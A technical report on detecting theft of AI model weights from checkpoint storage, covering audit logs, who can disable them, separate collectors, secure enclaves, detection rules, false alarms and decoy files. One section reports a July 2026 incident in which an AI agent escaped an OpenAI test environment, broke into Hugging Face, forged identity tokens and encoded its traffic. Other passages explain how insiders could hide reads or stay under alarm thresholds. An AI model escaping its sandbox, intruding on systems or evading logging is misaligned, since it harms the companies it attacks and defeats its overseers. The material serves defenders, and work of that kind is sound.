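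An operator with its own servers can get a further record from the device that holds the encryption keys. Entrust's *Audit Logging* describes a hardware security module, a sealed device that performs cryptographic operations without releasing its keys. The module generates the log entries itself, and the attached server only passes them on. The log can show that a key was used, but not which client program used it, because that information exists only on the server. The log is also of little use if the storage servers fetch the key once at startup, because an intruder on a running server can read the decrypted data without causing another entry.

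### Who can turn off the log

An administrator, or an intruder with the administrator's credentials, can hide a read by stopping the logging, exempting an account or machine from it, or deleting the records afterwards. The next table shows who can do this on each system and where a defender could find traces of it.

| System | Who can stop or narrow the logging | Where the change should appear |
|---|---|---|
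| Lustre changelog | Root on the metadata server, and on the management server for exemptions | The servers' own system logs, if they record commands |
| Storage Scale file audit logging | Root on the cluster | The nodes' own system logs, if they record commands |
| S3 server access logs | Anyone who may change the bucket's logging settings | CloudTrail's management events |
| CloudTrail data events | Anyone who may stop the trail or change its selectors | CloudTrail's management events and, for a stop, the final digest |
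| Google Data Access logs | Anyone who may change the audit settings | Admin Activity logs, which are always on |

Cloud services have a clear advantage in guarding against changes to the logging. On AWS, such a change is itself a call to an AWS service, so it appears in CloudTrail's 90-day Event history without any setup. A company that might not discover a theft within 90 days needs a trail that saves management events for longer. A cloud customer can also deny the people who run training jobs permission to change the logging.

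On a parallel file system, the same few people often run the servers, choose the log settings and could read the disks directly. Storage Scale's documented audit events do not include changes to the audit settings, and Lustre's changelog records file operations but not administrators' commands. A defender therefore depends on the operating system's logs, which an administrator with root access can alter unless another machine has already collected them.

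Exempting one machine from logging is harder to notice than turning logging off. If an administrator turns off all logging, the usual records from restarts and evaluations stop arriving, which a simple alert can detect. If the administrator exempts only one backup machine, nearly all of those records keep arriving. A program that compares the current logging settings with an approved copy every few minutes would catch both changes, provided it runs on a machine that the storage administrators do not control.

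CloudTrail's digests reveal deleted log files, and Storage Scale's compliant mode prevents deletion during the retention period. S3's server access logs have no comparable protection, but a separate trail on the log bucket can record who deletes the files. AWS says that when somebody deletes many files at once, CloudTrail records the `DeleteObjects` request and a `DeleteObject` event for each file, unless an administrator has filtered those individual events out. The names of the deleted files can show which hours the person wanted to hide.

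### Sending records to a separate collector

The usual solution to all three problems is to send each record to a collector, a log server with its own administrators and credentials. Suppose an intruder gains root on a Lustre metadata server at 02:00 and turns off records of file opens at 02:05. The collector still has everything it received before then, including the 02:00 login if the server also forwards its system log. It also shows that the records of file opens stopped at 02:05, but it cannot show what the intruder read afterwards.

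With plain forwarding, a collector can't easily distinguish a quiet server from one whose records somebody is discarding on the way. Entrust based its log on an extension of the common syslog format in which each sender signs and numbers its messages. The collector can then verify where a message came from and detect altered or missing messages. The signatures don't guarantee that a message is true, because an intruder who controls the sending server before it signs a record can make it sign a false one.

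The delay before a record leaves the server also matters. A Lustre reader that collects records continuously gives an intruder only seconds to interfere with them. S3's server access logs take hours to arrive, but until then AWS holds them, not the customer.

NIST's catalogue of security controls contains two relevant requirements, both in its baseline for high-impact systems, according to the copy on Open Security Architecture. The first requires organisations to combine records from different components into a single trail, with clocks that agree to within a stated tolerance. For checkpoint storage, this would make it possible to put the opening of a file, a change to the log settings and a large network transfer in the right order. The second requires organisations to let designated people or roles change what the system logs. If those people do not also run the storage, an ordinary storage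 administrator acting alone can't exempt a machine from logging.

### The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face

No public account of a checkpoint theft describes the storage logs in detail, but an intrusion at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, shows how investigators combine different records. In July 2026, an AI agent broke into the company's systems after escaping from an environment where OpenAI was testing its ability to find and exploit software flaws. Hugging Face believes the agent was trying to steal the solutions to the test.

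Hugging Face could not immediately tell what the agent had taken. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. Staff had a log of more than 17,000 of the agent's actions but were still assessing whether it had affected customers' data. They used AI models to analyse the log in hours rather than the days they would have expected.

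Hugging Face gave a fuller answer on 27 July in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026). According to the summary quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), the only customer content the agent had accessed was five datasets that appeared to be connected with the test. The agent had also read some operational records about searches.

Much of this evidence came from the agent's own logs. While stopping the attack, Hugging Face's staff recovered some of these logs from an outside machine that the agent had used as its base. They matched about 17,600 actions with records from their own platform, including those of the machines that process datasets. The agreement between two separate sets of records makes the account more convincing. But the recovered logs covered only the actions that the staff managed to retrieve, and few defenders will be able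 to recover an intruder's logs. Without them, Hugging Face would have had only its platform logs.

In the Hugging Face intrusion, the agent read from an internal database, and a record of access could not show whether it had taken a few entries or all of them. Network flow logs, which count the bytes transferred, ruled out a bulk extraction, according to *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), a summary by the IT company noze. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, rightly cautions that finding no bulk extraction in the logs the company reviewed does not mean that no data left. A password, for example, is only a few bytes long and would not stand out in normal traffic. Byte counts would be stronger evidence about whether model weights were copied, because a useful copy is hundreds of gigabytes.

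Two other findings affect how far an access log can be trusted. The agent obtained a key that the company used to sign identity tokens and created its own valid tokens. A system that accepted one would have recorded a legitimate identity, so the name in an access record is only as reliable as the protection of the signing key. The agent had also encoded much of its traffic. According to noze, a simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the secrets the agent had collected, and investigators found the rest in the logs only after reproducing the encoding.

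The intrusion also shows why the collector needs separate credentials. Because of an old configuration error, one stolen credential gave the agent administrator rights on several of the company's internal clusters. If a log server had accepted the same credential, the agent could have reached the logs as well.

### Reducing the places where anyone can read the weights

Because so many copies would leave weak records or none, some security specialists concentrate on limiting where the weights can go. The most detailed plan is in *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary draft of a standard for RAND's security level 5. A task force of engineers and security specialists wrote it with contributions from AI companies, and aims to make the level achievable by 2028 or 2029.

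The standard places all systems that work directly with the weights in weight enclaves, isolated networks that each occupy a single building. Training, fine-tuning, running the model and research into how it works internally all take place there. Only software that the organisation has tested and signed may run inside, and nobody may write and run code interactively. The enclaves sit within a larger network that has no connection to the outside world.

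Allowing only approved programs to open a shard would make the access log easier to interpret, as would RAND's level 3 rule against direct reads. Operations on the weights also require approval from two people, at least one from the group with the highest clearance. A record of those approvals would name both people, whereas a storage log often contains only a service account.

The strongest protection is a hardware-enforced limit on how fast data can leave the enclave. Thiergart and colleagues intend it to hold even if an attacker gets past all monitoring. They leave the exact limit open, but for copying the example model's 500 GB of 4-bit weights to take a year, it would have to be about 16 kB a second. That is enough for roughly 4,000 tokens (word fragments) of generated text a second.

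Such a limit would be far too low for a popular public chatbot. It is more plausible for a company that uses its best model mainly for its own research, which is the case the standard is meant to cover. To save bandwidth, the draft suggests processing results inside the enclave and sending out only what people need, leaving out the model's intermediate reasoning, for example. It acknowledges that this fails if the necessary output is not much smaller than the model.

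The enclave would affect every class of copy described above. A legitimate machine could still hold the weights in memory, but an intruder on that machine would face the same limit on outgoing data. Backups and replicas kept in another building would have to be carried there on encrypted disks, because the standard prohibits direct network connections between enclaves and a full copy would exceed the limit. Each disk would hold a complete copy that the storage log no longer covers, so a record of who has it becomes essential. The ban on direct connections may also make it impractical to train one model in several places at once, which Thiergart and colleagues treat as an open problem.

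The standard relies on the AI chips themselves to protect the weights from people who control the servers. Data would arrive at the chip encrypted, and the chip would deny the host computer access to the decrypted weights. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Paper* describes related principles for keeping a model's weights and users' data confidential while the model runs. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) argues that hardware protection could greatly reduce the number of ways to attack the weights. Thiergart and colleagues write that current products do not go far enough, because memory isolation on Nvidia's Blackwell chips still depends on a protected environment in the host's processor, and commercial designs do not aim to withstand physical attacks. An intruder might also combine several approved operations to get the weights out.

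The draft contains little about access logs. It calls for tamper-evident logs of the checks that verify each chip's identity and software, a count of the data that leaves an enclave, and a record of what escorted visitors do. It includes none of the controls in NIST's audit and accountability family, partly because the first version covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as those involving buildings and chips, and leaves most other controls to existing high-security frameworks. An operator who builds an enclave today would have to take the requirements for storage logs from those frameworks. The count of outgoing data would still be a valuable addition to those logs, because it covers every copy that leaves over the network, including copies that never passed through the storage system.

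## Recognising a theft among ordinary checkpoint reads

A thief who uses the evaluation account on an evaluation machine to read the 200 files of the export leaves the same records as a scheduled evaluation. No single record shows the difference, so a defender has to check whether that account normally reads from that machine, how many of the files it read, and whether any job needed them. These checks miss any copying that the storage system didn't record, such as a copy taken from a machine's memory.

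### Five rules for storage records

An operator can write five useful rules with little more than the access log and a few lists.

| Raise an alarm when | What the rule can catch | What sets it off innocently |
|---|---|---|
| A reader is not on the approved list | A personal account, or a service account on the wrong machine | A new kind of job, or a replacement machine that nobody added to the list |
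| An account or machine reads a model for the first time | Stolen credentials on an unfamiliar machine | New staff, new hardware, short-lived cloud machines |
| One client reads a complete set of shards | A full copy made on one machine | Backup, conversion, evaluation, loading a model to serve users |
| Someone reads an old checkpoint that no job needs | Theft of a version that few people watch | Going back to an earlier checkpoint after training goes wrong, or research on how the model developed |
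| Anyone reads a decoy | Someone searching for weights or copying whole directories | Backups, virus scanners, curious staff |

The approved list is much stronger if it contains combinations instead of single names. For example, it could allow the evaluation account only on a machine where the scheduler shows an evaluation job. A thief who submitted an ordinary-looking evaluation job would still pass. On Lustre, merged file opens can also prevent the rule from catching an unapproved machine.

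The rule about first-time readers should apply to a model or training run, not to single files. A job that saves a checkpoint every hour creates 1,000 new shards each time, so every reader of those shards is a first-time reader. Even where files last longer, users often read files that are new to them. *Detecting Insider Information Theft Using Features from File Access Logs* (Gates, Li and colleagues, 2014) studied a source-code repository where each user read an average of about 600 different files in the test period, about 300 of which were new to that user.

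One machine reading a complete set of shards is most suspicious when the shards belong to a training checkpoint. If the restart software gives each machine only its own part of the model, no training machine needs all 1,000 shards, and few machines have enough memory for 14 TB. A complete read of the export is little evidence of theft, because evaluation and serving jobs need the whole model. Detecting a complete read also requires a log that covers every shard, since a missing mask on one Lustre metadata target could make a complete copy look partial.

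Old checkpoints have few legitimate readers, so a read of one is easy to check. The operator needs a current list of the checkpoints that jobs are configured to use, and the list has to cover copies held in backups and snapshots.

### How many false alarms a rule produces

A rule's false-alarm rate is the share of innocent cases it flags. Even a low rate produces many false alarms when nearly every case is innocent. Suppose a cluster has 2,000 legitimate loading sessions a day, each consisting of one job loading a checkpoint or an export. A rule with a false-alarm rate of 0.5% would raise 10 false alarms a day, or 3,650 a year. If one theft happened that year and the rule caught it, only one alarm in 3,651 would be real.

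Suppose people start 20 of those sessions by hand and software starts the rest. The same rule, applied only to those 20, would raise about 37 false alarms a year. If each alarm took an hour to check, the checking would take about one working week a year instead of ten hours a day.

The rule no longer examines the other 1,980 sessions, so it would miss a thief using a service account. The approved list suits those sessions better, because software reads checkpoints on a schedule that a program can verify.

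Another way to reduce false alarms is to raise an alarm only when two rules agree. If each rule had a false-alarm rate of 0.5% and their errors were independent, all 2,000 sessions would produce only 18 false alarms a year. In practice the errors often coincide. For example, new evaluation machines are first-time readers and may also be missing from the approved list. Requiring two rules to agree also misses any theft that sets off only one.

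### Published tests on access logs

None of the evaluations described here used checkpoint storage. They tested systems that watch people reading documents, source code and other company data.

The most relevant study, *Facade* (Kantchelian, Neo and colleagues, 2024), tests a system of the same name that Google has used against insider threats since 2018. Facade compares two summaries of each access. One describes the employee by job type and by the colleagues with whom they share meetings, code reviews and managers. The other describes the document, database table or internal service by the people who have used it before. A neural network turns each summary into a list of numbers, and Facade treats the access as suspicious if the two lists are far apart.

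Training the network requires no examples of theft. If Alice opened one document and Bob another, the training software treats these as normal accesses and creates two artificial ones by swapping the documents. The network learns to tell the real accesses from the artificial ones, so it flags an access that is unusual for the employee who made it, even if many other people use the same document.

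In the test, 15 Google employees spent two weeks looking for sensitive information outside their normal work. One of the four assignments was to look for AI research, including source code and model weights. The volunteers used their own accounts and did not take any data out of the company. Facade ranked all employees every day by their activity over the previous seven days. Analysts doing ten investigations a day would have found three or four of the 15 volunteers.

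Ten investigations a day is few for a company with over 100,000 employees, but it adds up to 3,650 a year, and at that level the system missed most of the volunteers. The result also assumes that an analyst who examines an attacker always recognises the attack. However, analysts need to find only one suspicious access to start an investigation that can uncover the rest. The most suspicious single access in the test ranked within the top 0.0003% of all accesses.

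Facade would be harder to use on checkpoints. Kantchelian and colleagues state that it cannot detect theft by employees whose work already involves the stolen files, and that it does not cover service accounts or AI agents, which have no meetings or managers. Most legitimate checkpoint reads come from those groups. Facade also ignores the first access to any new resource, because the resource has no earlier users. An operator could avoid this by treating a whole training run as one resource.

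Gates and colleagues tested a simpler method on a year of logs from about 2,000 users. They simulated thefts by adding reads of every file under a randomly chosen directory to a user's record. Their best method multiplied the number of files new to the user by a measure of how far the user's reading had shifted, judged against the reading histories of all users. For thefts of 1,000 to 2,500 files, it detected about 80% with 2.5% false positives. Counting new files alone produced nearly 5% false positives at the same detection rate.

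The comparison rests on only 12 simulated thefts of that size. A rate of 2.5% also means investigating about 50 innocent people in each period of roughly a month. The method uses distances in the directory tree, so it should detect an outsider to the project more reliably than a researcher who reads neighbouring checkpoints every day.

A broader study, *Detecting Insider Threats in a Real Corporate Database*, used over 100 measures of computer activity from about 5,500 users. Among the 50 most suspicious user-days in two months of data, insider activity was up to 65 times as common as in the data overall. Even so, if only one user-day in 10,000 were malicious, more than 99% of the selected days would be innocent.

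### Decoy checkpoints

A decoy checkpoint looks like a saved model, but no job uses it. Yuill, Zappe and colleagues described the idea for ordinary file servers, which would send an alarm when anyone opened a bait file with a name such as `passwords.txt`. On checkpoint storage, the access log can supply the alarm. This has an advantage over decoys that contact the defender when opened. *WiP* (2024), a paper on combining several kinds of deception, points out that those may not work if the thief opens them offline.

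The best figures on false alarms come from Ben Salem's *Towards Effective Masquerade Attack Detection* (2012). She asked 52 computer science students, in four groups of 13, to place decoy documents on their own computers, and recorded how often the decoys were opened over about a week.

| Decoys per student | Accidental openings in the group |
|---|---|
| 10 | 2 |
| 20 | 6 |
| 30 | 9 |
| 40 | 24 |

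The students knew which files were decoys, but Ben Salem thinks that media players scanning the music folder probably caused some of the openings. Backup programs, virus scanners and, on Storage Scale, commands that only display file attributes could do the same on a checkpoint system.

She also asked 40 people to act as intruders and look for financial information on a computer that contained decoys. All of them opened at least one decoy within ten minutes, and 27 within two. Location mattered a lot. Twenty-eight intruders opened the decoy in one location, where no student had opened one by accident, while nine of the 40 decoys attracted no intruders.

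These intruders had to search an unfamiliar computer and did not know about the decoys. An engineer who knows where the real export is has no reason to open a decoy elsewhere, which may be why many of the experts RAND consulted think decoys are ineffective. The results give more reason to expect decoys to work against an outsider with stolen credentials who has to look around first.

A decoy inside the real export's directory could also catch some people who know the location. Loading software that reads only the files named in an index will skip the decoy, but a program that copies the whole directory will read it. The operator should first test that the loading software skips the decoy, because some software may load every file with a matching name. The backup program will also read the decoy every night, so the rule should allow one read at the scheduled time and raise an alarm on a second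 read.

One decoy file may be enough because a thief needs the whole model. Defenders need more decoys when a thief can choose what to take. In an experiment described in *WiP*, students acting as bankers could earn extra by diverting loan requests to a private lender. The experimenters detected all the diverted loans after making 20% of the requests fake.

Decoys also have to look real. *Making Honey Files Sweeter* (2021) reports that newer ransomware uses several tricks to avoid traditional bait files. A decoy shard should therefore match its neighbours in size, naming style and format. *Mitigating Data Exfiltration in Storage-as-a-Service Clouds* (2016) proposes replicas so similar to the originals that a thief may take the wrong file. With four fake exports beside the real one, a thief choosing at random would have a one in five chance of taking the real one. But the fakes would take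 up 8 TB, and a legitimate job might load one by mistake.

A more recent design shows decoys only to people already under suspicion. In Mitsubishi Electric's *Insider Threat Detection Using Decoy* (2025), software scores each user's file access and shows decoys to users whose scores pass a threshold, on topics that seem to interest them. Opening a decoy lowers the threshold for further alarms about that user. Other users don't see the decoys, so they shouldn't open them by accident. The company has built a prototype for files viewed in a web browser but has not yet measured how well it works. Training software opens files by their paths, so a checkpoint system would need another way to show a decoy to only one user.

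### Whether an alarm can arrive in time

At 10 Gbit/s, a machine receives 1.25 GB a second and can copy the 2 TB export in about 27 minutes. At 100 Gbit/s, the copy takes 2 minutes and 40 seconds. The table shows how much of the export a thief would have copied by the time the record of the first read arrived. The delay for Lustre is an assumption, and the CloudTrail figures are Cox's measurements.

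| Log | Delay | Copied at 10 Gbit/s | Copied at 100 Gbit/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lustre changelog with a continuous reader | 10 seconds | Under 1% | 6% |
| CloudTrail, average | 2.5 minutes | 9% | 94% |
| CloudTrail, 99% of events | Just over 5 minutes | 19% | All |
| Google usage log | 15 to 75 minutes | 56% to all | All |
| S3 server access log | A few hours | All | All |

Only the Lustre changelog could help interrupt a theft at both speeds. CloudTrail could do so at 10 Gbit/s if the response is quick. If an alarm arrived after five minutes and an analyst needed another 15 to assess it, the thief would already have three quarters of the export. The other two logs are mainly useful for investigating afterwards.

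How soon an alarm goes off also depends on the rule. A read by an unapproved reader, or of a decoy, can set off an alarm at the first record, while a rule that waits for all 200 files can't raise one until the copying is nearly finished. Lowering the threshold to 20 files would raise the alarm after 160 seconds at 10 Gbit/s, plus the log's delay, but would also flag more people who had a reason to read part of the model.

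At 100 Gbit/s, only an automatic response would be fast enough. In the earlier example, a program that suspended every flagged account would stop ten legitimate sessions a day, so automatic suspension suits only rules with very few false alarms, such as one that flags reads of a well-placed decoy. On Lustre, the operator would have to disconnect the machine reading the file, because the metadata server checks permissions only when a program opens a file, and changing them would not stop a read already under way.

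An alarm that comes too late to stop the read may still come before the weights leave the site. Suppose the thief first copies the export to another machine in the cluster, reduces it to 500 GB and sends it out at 1 Gbit/s. The transfer would take about 67 minutes, which gives the defender time to act on a CloudTrail record. If the thief reads directly from S3 to a machine outside the company, the weights leave during the read itself, so an alarm after the read is too late to stop them.

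### Thefts spread over weeks

A patient thief can copy five export files a day and have all 200 after 40 days. That is 50 GB a day, too little to trigger a rule that looks for a sudden rise in reads. Systems that score behaviour have the same weakness, according to Mitsubishi Electric, because an insider can stay below the threshold by taking files in small quantities. Facade's seven-day window would cover at most 35 of the files at once. Facade also gives little extra weight to similar accesses by one person, so the 35 would count for hardly more than one.

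If a rule learns what is normal from past activity, the theft can also become part of the normal pattern. CloudTrail Insights recalculates its baseline every day from the past 28 days, according to AWS's *Costs for Insights events*, so by the fifth week of a theft the baseline would include the thief's reads. Insights may not count successful reads. According to AWS's announcement on its Cloud Operations Blog, the call-rate test for data events covers only writes, but *Working with CloudTrail Insights* (2025) mentions no such limit.

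Gates and colleagues tested this kind of patience by letting the simulated thief read one file from the target directory in advance. That single read weakened the methods that compared users only with their own past, and it helped the thief nearly as much as most of the more elaborate preparations they tried. Methods that also used other people's histories were less affected. The rule about first-time readers has the same weakness, because once an analyst has dismissed the first alarm about a machine, its later reads no longer count as new. Approving the machine only for a fixed period or a named job would limit the damage.

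A cumulative count works better against a slow theft. For each reader, a program lists the different export files that the reader has ever opened. At five files a day, the thief reaches half the model on day 20, and an alarm at that point leaves 100 files to protect. Even S3's server access log would usually be fast enough, since a delay of a few hours would let the thief take only about one more day's files.

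The count works well for personal accounts that have no reason to read the whole model, but it fails for the evaluation account, which legitimately reads all 200 files on its first day. Comparing how much that account reads in total with the scheduler's list of jobs would not help much either. If evaluation jobs load the export 100 times a day, they read 200 TB, and the thief's 50 GB adds only 0.025%.

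A thief could also divide the files among several accounts so that no account reaches the threshold. To catch this, the operator can keep one more list for each model, containing every file that anyone has read outside a known job. That list fills up at the same pace however many accounts the thief uses. On Lustre, harmless activity may also fill it up, since opening a file just to read its header counts as reading the file. Where the log includes byte counts, the program can leave out such small reads.

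The site has to keep the lists for as long as the files are worth stealing, which may be longer than it keeps its detailed logs. The lists are small enough to keep for years. They are hardly needed for hourly training checkpoints, because a job that retains only its last five checkpoints deletes each one within hours. Slow theft threatens the files that stay in place for weeks, such as exports, backups and the few checkpoints that a company keeps permanently.
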